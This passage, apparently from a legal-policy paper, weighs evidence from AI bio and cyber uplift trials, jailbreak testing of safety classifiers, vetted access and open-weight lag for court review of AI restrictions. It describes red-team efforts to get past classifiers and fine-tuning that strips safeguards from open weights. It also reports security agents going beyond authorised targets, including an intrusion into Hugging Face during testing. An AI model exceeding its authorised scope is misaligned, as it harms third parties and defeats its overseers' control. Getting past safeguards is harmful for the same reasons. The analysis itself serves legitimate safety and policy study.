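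Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy, a safer task that needs some of the same skills. They report a confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. Small groups produce wide intervals because a few lucky or talented people can change the result.

A court that hears only a ratio can misjudge the size of an effect. A model that raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 doubles it, as does one that raises it from 20 to 40 percent, but the second adds 200 times as many successes. The court also needs to know what the model was compared with. A comparison with the internet alone measures what AI adds in general, but an order against one model requires a comparison with the next best model that attackers could use instead.

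Benchmarks are quicker and cheaper than controlled experiments, but they only test how well a model solves a fixed set of problems by itself. A high score in biology shows that the model can produce good answers, but not how much it would help a novice, who may not know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or have the skill to use a right one.

### Trials of written plans

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI published well-known early trials in which people worked out parts of a biological attack on paper. Neither found a statistically significant effect. The models they tested are now far out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

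In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed seven leading developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic has also run a harder trial, in which biologists with doctorates write a full laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders check for 18 possible failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a control group with only the internet. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

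By April 2026, Anthropic had repeated the trial with Claude Mythos Preview. The 12 biologists who used it averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than a control group of six. Ten others who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The comparison between the two models is closer to what a court would need, but Anthropic reported statistical significance only against the control group.

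Biologists using Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than an earlier group, which used Opus 4.5 and averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the earlier group also had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours of work. Each group had only ten people, few enough for odd results to appear.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for concern. In November 2025 it counted an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal of growing capability. In April 2026 it used 1.8. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below the old threshold but well above the new one. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change, because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and it had warned that the threshold might move. Still, a court should ask when a developer chose its threshold and what the result would have been under the previous one.

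A judge could infer from these trials that recent models help trained biologists write better plans. This evidence would help a government under the EU's *Pfizer* standard because it is more than conjecture, but it would probably not be enough under *Brown*, since every plan still contained errors that would have made it fail.

### Expert ratings and tabletop exercises

Anthropic's evidence on its later models relies more on expert judgment. For Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. With only three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the gap. In a separate trial, five teams of three planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical gaps.

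The strongest sign of danger came from a peaceful exercise about protecting crops from an engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with Mythos 5 and an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The exercise did not measure the time saved, because no team worked without the model.

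Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1 in September, and this time the specialists scored slightly higher. Its expert ratings also varied widely. Two chemistry experts compared the model's help to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it zero.

In court, evidence like this would resemble expert testimony. It can show where a model helps and where it fails, which matters if officials want to block only the dangerous part, but it is weaker proof of how much danger the model adds. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 did not replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The company could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

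### The Active Site laboratory trial

The best public evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The control group could use the internet. The other group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous help.

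The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group did better in some other respects. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7 versus 62.5 percent. A government's lawyer would cite this significant difference, while a developer's lawyer would cite the main result. The main result deserves more weight, because researchers who compare many outcomes are likely to find a significant difference by chance. Growing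 cells is also a routine skill that thousands of harmless laboratories use.

Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies, including the Los Alamos pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were much smaller, with at most ten participants. A trial can also fail to find uplift because its tasks are too easy. Anthropic reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that its own laboratory study found no uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI. That left little room for a model to help. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, because few people in either group finished.

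### What the null result leaves open

Active Site's main finding is a null result. The trial did not detect an effect, but this does not prove that there was none. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

Hong and colleagues express the result as a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applying those ratios to the control group's success rate shows how wide the range is:

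| Risk ratio | Novices who would finish, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.24 (bottom of the interval) | 16 |
| 0.79 (observed) | 52 |
| 1 (no effect) | 66 |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | 172 |

The trial's result is therefore compatible with AI helping more than 100 extra novices in every 1,000 to finish, and also with AI reducing the number who finish. If three people a year seriously tried to build a dangerous virus, and the real task was as easy as the proxy, AI would add about one success every three years at the top of the interval, which could be a disaster. The real figure would be much lower, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. But the null result by itself does not rule out a serious effect.

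The trial also had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. So few participants did that the researchers calculate the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The result does count against very large effects. It would be good evidence against a minister's claim that mid-2025 models made novices ten times more likely to finish such work.

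For smaller effects, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. On this evidence, a government that must prove the danger, as under *Brown*, would lose, and so would a developer that must prove its model safe before getting a permit. Anthropic held itself to something like the developer's burden when it added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift. That was a sensible precaution for a company, but a court should not treat the inability to rule out a danger as proof that it exists.

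Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis combining all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with about an 86 percent probability that the effect was positive. A judge deciding on the balance of probabilities could accept that AI helped somewhat, but would still have to decide whether that much help creates a pressing need for a restriction.

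### Why written and hands-on results differ

Novices improve much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Its confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, and even the low end is a substantial improvement.

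Computer tasks draw on what a chatbot does well, such as finding and explaining facts. In a laboratory, people also need to handle equipment, keep samples clean and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a technique is easier to copy after watching it. The models also made mistakes in choosing DNA sequences and materials, and novices had trouble spotting these mistakes.

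A written plan can therefore overstate what someone could do. Anthropic acknowledged that, in its virus trial, a large gap would remain between protocol and execution even if the protocol were perfect. But a laboratory trial can understate the danger. Active Site's volunteers had four hours of AI training, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might practise for months, recruit a trained biologist or use better tools built around the model.

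A court could use both kinds of evidence if it kept them separate. A written-plan trial is relevant to a threat from people who already have laboratory skills but may lack knowledge. The hands-on result is more informative about a threat from complete novices.

### Cyber capability

The gap between a benchmark and a real attack is smaller in hacking, because a model can do much of the work itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking challenges and on simulated company networks that they must break into step by step. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks.

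OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon produced similar results. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 71.4 percent of expert-level tasks and completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. It failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 3 and 56 percent.

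The exact success rate matters less if an attacker can keep trying. At 20 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts would have about an 89 percent chance of at least one success. But in a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. A judge could infer that such a model is dangerous to poorly defended networks, but the test is much weaker evidence of danger to a well-defended bank.

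The results also go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations. Once a model passes every test, the tests can no longer measure how much further its abilities go.

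A perfect score can also be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known browser flaws. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it remembered. The company then built a version of the benchmark using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor on that version too, and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

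Those two discoveries are stronger evidence than any score, because finding unknown flaws in real software is the hazardous capability itself. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability Critical, a rating it had never given one of its models before. A government could easily show that such a capability exists, but it would still have to show how much more an attacker could do with Astra than with other tools.

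For that comparison, tests of rival models are more useful than another test of Astra. In joint preliminary cyber tests, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government testers, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models. Kimi K3's developer planned to release its weights in July 2026, so it is a good example of what a foreign attacker could use despite a US restriction. That performance gap supports a restriction on the strongest American models more than the June comparison did, when Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could match Fable on the minor flaws in Amazon's report. Whether a rival model counts as a substitute depends on which task the government is worried about.

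The lead may not last. In 2025, AISI found that models with downloadable weights trailed the best models by six to ten months. Its later tests showed a narrower gap, although it cautioned that the narrower gap might not hold for the most recent advances. If the gap is only a few months, exclusive control could delay attackers, but probably not for years.

### Who runs the tests, and how quickly they age

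Developers have an interest in the results, because a finding of serious danger can delay a release. They also choose the participants, the thresholds and, for the most part, what to publish. A court could reasonably give more weight to results that hurt the developer, such as OpenAI's Critical rating, than to a company's assurance that its own model is safe. An agency defending an order has the opposite interest, so a court should examine its tests just as carefully.

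Outside testers help with this problem. The nonprofit SecureBio tested another OpenAI model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, though people still had to correct the model's judgment. Active Site used independent randomisation and kept its investigators from knowing who had AI. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run.

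Good trials are slow. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 less than four months after the results appeared in February 2026. Neither side in a case about Mythos 5 could therefore rely heavily on how novices had performed with 2025 models.

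METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check individual models in between. It says this works only if developers can tighten safeguards after release, which they cannot do once people have downloaded the weights. A government could temporarily restrict a model on the same timetable, limiting it to vetted users while researchers ran a controlled trial. Officials would have to start the trial promptly and publish enough about its methods for the developer to challenge them.

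## Tests of safeguards: whether milder measures work as well

Active Site's trial measured what AI models add when no classifier blocks them. A court deciding whether exclusive control is necessary also needs to know how much danger remains when safeguards are running.

### Filters on requests and answers

Developers often use classifiers as filters, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June order. Anthropic trains its "constitutional" classifiers on artificial examples, which it generates from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and needed 23 percent more computing power.

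Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor that needs much less computation. A simple probe monitors the model's internal activity as it generates text, and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier to check. Testers spent roughly 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. They found one serious weakness, which worked on more than five of the eight questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got all eight answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

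This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is much harder to break than the previous version. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the previous version, about 3.7 times the new system's rate. If the two versions were equally weak, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about 15 percent of the time. Everyone on the research team worked for Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort.

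An attacker who gets past the safeguards may also end up with a less useful model. Two attacks on older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32.3 percent in the other. The difference between these results suggests that a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

Filters burden people whose harmless questions look dangerous. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the new system in the background on real traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, or one in 2,000. That is an average across all users. If one query in 1,000 concerned microbiology and all the refusals fell on those, half of the microbiology queries would be refused. A court would need the refusal rate for legitimate researchers. Cunningham and colleagues give only indirect evidence of it, reporting that the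 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

These results also provide little evidence about hacking, where the same request often serves both attackers and defenders. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its cyber safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

### Monitoring and account removal

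Monitoring makes trial and error much harder, because a developer can look across a user's whole history and close the account if a pattern suggests an attack. In the classifier test, people made about 114 attempts an hour on average, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find, or roughly 3,400 attempts at that pace. On a public service, so many questions about weapons would give the developer plenty of reason to close the account before the attacker found the weakness. The attacker could open another account, so closing accounts works better when the developer also checks identities.

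Monitoring may come too late if one answer gives an attacker the missing step in making a pathogen, but an attack on a company network usually takes many steps, and each is another chance to notice it.

Even accurate monitoring can produce mostly false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom are attackers. A monitor that catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. The developer would need staff to review these cases before closing accounts, which would mean reading private conversations.

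How well these safeguards work depends on their detection rates, which a court should ask for. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls on approved security users, but its August 2026 announcement gives no detection rate and says the company was still improving the system. A useful test would hide paid attackers among ordinary users, then count how many attackers the monitors caught before those attackers got what they wanted, and how many innocent users lost their accounts.

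### Vetted access for security work

Vetted access lets a developer relax its filters for people it has checked. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave approved defenders fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware, but continued to block requests for help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. In August 2026 it added two levels of access under a programme called Daybreak. Blue removes the outside filters from the company's general model, and Red provides a model trained specially for security research. OpenAI measured how many advanced hacking requests each arrangement completed:

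| Who has access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue users | GPT-5.6 Sol without outside filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red users | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outside filters made almost no difference, so the model's trained refusals did nearly all the blocking on these requests. But the test measured how often a model responds when someone simply asks, and it may respond far more often to a skilled person trying to get around its refusals.

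The test also does not show whether vetting keeps attackers out. OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations, and since September it has required individual users to have hardware security keys. Even so, if each of 1,000 approved users had a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing their account to an attacker, the chance of at least one account being stolen in a year would be about 63 percent. A government could use that figure to argue for exclusive control, but a stolen account is much less dangerous than stolen weights, because the developer can monitor and close an account but can do nothing about a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

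An AI agent may exceed its authorisation even when its user has been vetted. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July, OpenAI trained its next security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to attack only the targets a researcher had authorised. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports a test in which the model had a difficult task and could reach several easy targets that were off limits. It went out of bounds in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. The observed rate fell to zero when OpenAI added safety instructions, though violations might still appear in a longer test.

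OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. By default, these customers can use it through OpenAI's API only from approved networks. An early project used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, many of which Mozilla has since fixed. A rule confining such a model to one laboratory could prevent some of this defensive work, unless the laboratory did it for everyone else.

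O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that vetting favours companies that can afford compliance contracts and leaves the volunteers who maintain open-source software exposed. This is a blogger's opinion, but the concern is reasonable because large companies depend on that software. OpenAI has partly responded by extending Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. Exclusive control would harm the volunteers more, since none of them could qualify.

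Other developers have made similar choices. Riley reports that Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and that in October 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three levels of access. Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into that programme. These decisions show that developers consider vetted access workable, but they also earn money from the customers they approve.

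### When the weights are public

Classifiers, monitoring and vetted access all depend on the developer running the model. Each request reaches the developer's computers, where the classifier checks it and the developer can see which account sent it. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own computers and can leave out the classifier. The developer cannot see what they ask and has no account to close.

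The model's own refusals come with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change how the model responds. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that further training can consistently undo earlier safeguards on open models within several hundred steps. A hosted model's classifiers could therefore pass the hardest test, yet the model could have almost no protection once its weights are stolen or publicly released.

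O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent language models from learning dangerous material by removing documents related to biological threats from their training text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Software first searched the documents for suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In the milder version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents during the final stage and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

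Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats and had little effect on their performance in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text). The filtered models were still resistant, and filtering outperformed safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten.

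This is probably the most important result for open models, since the protection remains after someone downloads the weights. But each retraining attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a government laboratory could use far more computing power. The researchers also tested only what the models knew, using multiple-choice and similar questions, and did not test whether the models could help someone in a laboratory. They tried to make the questions hard to guess, because in the original test choosing the longest of four answers gave the right one 46 percent of the time.

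A weakness of filtering is that the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. This matters less if people could easily find the information without AI, but more if they have a document they cannot understand and the model can explain it.

Filtering also suits some hazards better than others. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and keep most of biology, though virologists would lose a useful assistant. Removing hacking skill would be much harder, because a model that can write and repair software already has much of the knowledge needed to attack it. A government could therefore argue more convincingly that releasing the weights of a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills defeats every milder measure.

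That argument supports withholding the weights but not exclusive control, because several developers could keep their weights secure and let people use their models through a service. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest combining filtering with vetted access. A developer could remove the dangerous material from a hosted model and let it consult a separate database of that material only when a trusted user asks. An approved virologist would keep most of the benefit, and someone who stole the weights without the database would get a much less dangerous model.

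### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some checks work outside AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask customers who they are and what they need the DNA for. This burdens the suppliers and researchers whose orders take longer, while everyone else can use AI as before.

Because screening also covers users of foreign models, it can stop more attacks than exclusive control. Suppose ten groups want to make a pathogen, and nine could get good enough help from a foreign model that anyone can download. Exclusive control over American models would stop at most one group, while screening that caught 80 percent of dangerous orders would stop eight. If only the best American model could help the groups, exclusive control might stop all ten, so the comparison depends heavily on how good the foreign models are.

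Screening fails when a supplier does not take part or its software misses a dangerous sequence. It also does little against a state laboratory that can make its own DNA, and nothing against a cyberattack. The Active Site trial cannot show how much screening would help, because the researchers supplied the materials. Regulators could test screening by placing harmless orders that should trigger a check and counting how many suppliers filled them. Without such a test, a government would have trouble arguing that screening is inadequate.

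### Withholding one discovery

A developer can also keep a particular discovery secret and leave the capability that produced it in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics.

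In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published a similar discovery. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers with little risk. The two decisions resemble narrow tailoring, since the companies kept a discovery secret only when it concerned cryptography that people rely on.

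Secrecy of this kind does much less harm than confining every model that is good at mathematics, but it still does some. Outside cryptographers cannot check the findings, and a company that does not know which algorithms are weak may replace more of its systems than it needs to. The AI companies are also restricting a narrow part of the capability by adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This could hinder honest researchers, whose attempts to break cryptography are how people learn to trust it.

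The secrecy may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third developer could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. The reason for secrecy will weaken as others adopt those standards.

The companies withheld the findings voluntarily, though they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. If officials had ordered them to keep quiet, a US court would probably have treated the order as a prior restraint, as in *Progressive*. The government would have had a stronger argument than in that case if it could show that a specific flaw affected systems in daily use and that people were already replacing those systems.

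### Why layers need testing together

Developers usually combine several safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical cyber rating. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards first, and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. OpenAI had also paused a large training run for future versions and restarted it on 28 August after introducing stricter safety and security requirements.

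Astra's public safeguards have to be strong because the restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, may not be much more capable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most cyber tasks. But according to Riley, the security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but a court would need to know how much risk remains.

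Testing each layer separately cannot show how many attacks would get past all of them. Suppose the model's refusals stop 90 percent of attacks, a classifier stops 99 percent, and monitoring stops 90 percent. If the layers fail independently, one attack in 10,000 succeeds. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the other two, one in 100 succeeds, which is 100 times as many.

Some combinations of safeguards work well. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the pair stopped more attacks than either did alone. O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics. Filtering could not stop the model from using dangerous information that someone supplied, but circuit breaking made that harder. An attack that combined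 two approaches still defeated each safeguard alone and both together.

A test of the whole package of safeguards should let attackers learn from their failures and change their approach, as real ones would. It should also let the developer monitor the attackers and close their accounts, since leaving monitoring out would make the package look weaker than it is.

### Comparing a package with exclusive control

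None of these tests compares exclusive control with a full package of milder measures against the same threat. Most measure a single safeguard, and those that combine safeguards cover only a few layers. None accounts for the risk that would remain under exclusive control.

The comparison would have to cover every route an attacker could take. The invented figures below illustrate such a comparison for a group seeking help with a pathogen. Each is the yearly chance of a successful attack if one developer holds the model in each case and DNA screening stops 80 percent of attacks whichever route the group takes.

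| Route | Milder package with DNA screening | Exclusive control without screening | Exclusive control with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past filters on the public service | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| Misusing a vetted account | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Stealing the weights | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Using a foreign model | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Total | 0.18% | 0.75% | 0.15% |

On these figures, the milder package is much safer than exclusive control alone. But a government could require DNA screening as well as exclusive control, so the fair comparison is between the milder package, at 0.18 percent, and exclusive control with screening, at 0.15 percent. Exclusive control then passes the strict necessity test, because it removes another 0.03 percentage points of risk. It fails if the court accepts that much extra risk to preserve access for everyone who would otherwise lose it. It also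 fails if the sole holder's chance of causing a comparable disaster is more than 0.03 percentage points higher than that of a developer that serves the public.

Until someone runs this comparison, the burden of proof may decide the case. Under the rule in *Playboy*, a developer could cite the classifier results and propose classifiers with a vetting programme as a plausible alternative. The government would then have to prove that this combination would fail. Jailbreaks that worked against both measures together would be strong evidence of that, as would signs that people the vetting was meant to exclude often get access to vetted accounts.

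Researchers could measure some of the table's entries fairly directly. Hired attackers could test the filters and the vetted accounts, and security specialists could try to steal a harmless file protected the same way as the weights. The risk from foreign models is harder to measure because it depends on what other developers will release. In this example, that risk is the largest entry in every column.

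## Observation of deployed systems: whether restrictions hold and what they cost

How soon attackers could switch to a foreign model depends on what other developers do next, but past releases give some idea. If foreign developers usually take years to catch up with American laboratories, exclusive control clearly advances its aim. If they usually take weeks, exclusive control may fail at the suitability step, before a court considers any milder measure.

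### How long a capability stays closed

Researchers measure the delay by taking the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and finding when a closed model first reached the same score. The research group Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, have done this for general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate the delay for hacking.

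| Estimate | Date | Ability | Open models measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The measured lag depends partly on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. A court would care more about the first number, because it shows how long the capability stayed closed. The October estimate for hacking needs the same correction. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between closed models from March (157) and April (162). Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had planned to publish the weights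 at the end of August, only four to six months after those models came out.

The choice of test matters even more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed them at turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. An open model may therefore have already caught up on the one skill a government is worried about, even if the average lag is six months.

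Other evidence suggests that the usual estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are too short. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, which makes it look more capable than it is. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

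Open models may also take longer to match the large jumps. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cyber index in April 2026, and by October no open model had matched it. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a gap of five points could be partly noise.

AISI says its results support no conclusions about other capabilities. A government that wanted to confine a pathogen model would need a separate estimate of the lag in biology.

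### Falling costs

When a model's weights are released, well-funded groups gain access to its capabilities immediately, while everyone else has to wait until they can afford to run it. That wait is getting shorter. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. At the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 each with DeepSeek.

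According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card in August 2025 matched the best models from a year or less earlier. This affects enforcement as well as price. A company that rents out computers can watch for abuse and close an account, but it cannot do either when a model runs on someone's own desktop.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open model GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each and with no human input. Developers often publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who can read the code can work out what was wrong. The attack was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers ran the test offline and could not reproduce the result with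 Chrome. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

### Theft and copying

There is little public evidence about stolen weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. The leak came from people who had permission to hold the weights, which shows why checking users works better when they never receive the weights. The lag between open and closed models is evidence that no one has stolen and published a leading model's weights, because that would have nearly eliminated the lag. But a spy agency would keep stolen weights to itself, so the most serious thefts might never affect the lag.

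A developer can copy a rival's model without stealing it, by asking it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Similar performance is weak evidence of copying, since two companies can reach the same level independently.

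If the suspicion is right, it helps the case for exclusive control. Withholding weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for about eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out. A model that no outsider can query would be much harder to copy this way, and vetted access would give some of the same protection if the developer watched for users who collected answers in bulk. Nobody knows how many months either restriction would add, because nobody has measured how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from copying.

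### The record of chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so these controls have a longer record than any restriction on models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The controls probably explain only part of that difference, because American companies would have bought many chips anyway.

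Chinese companies built the leading open-weight models with about a seventh as much computing power as American companies had. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The chip shortage may have kept Chinese developers behind the closed American models, but they still followed within months.

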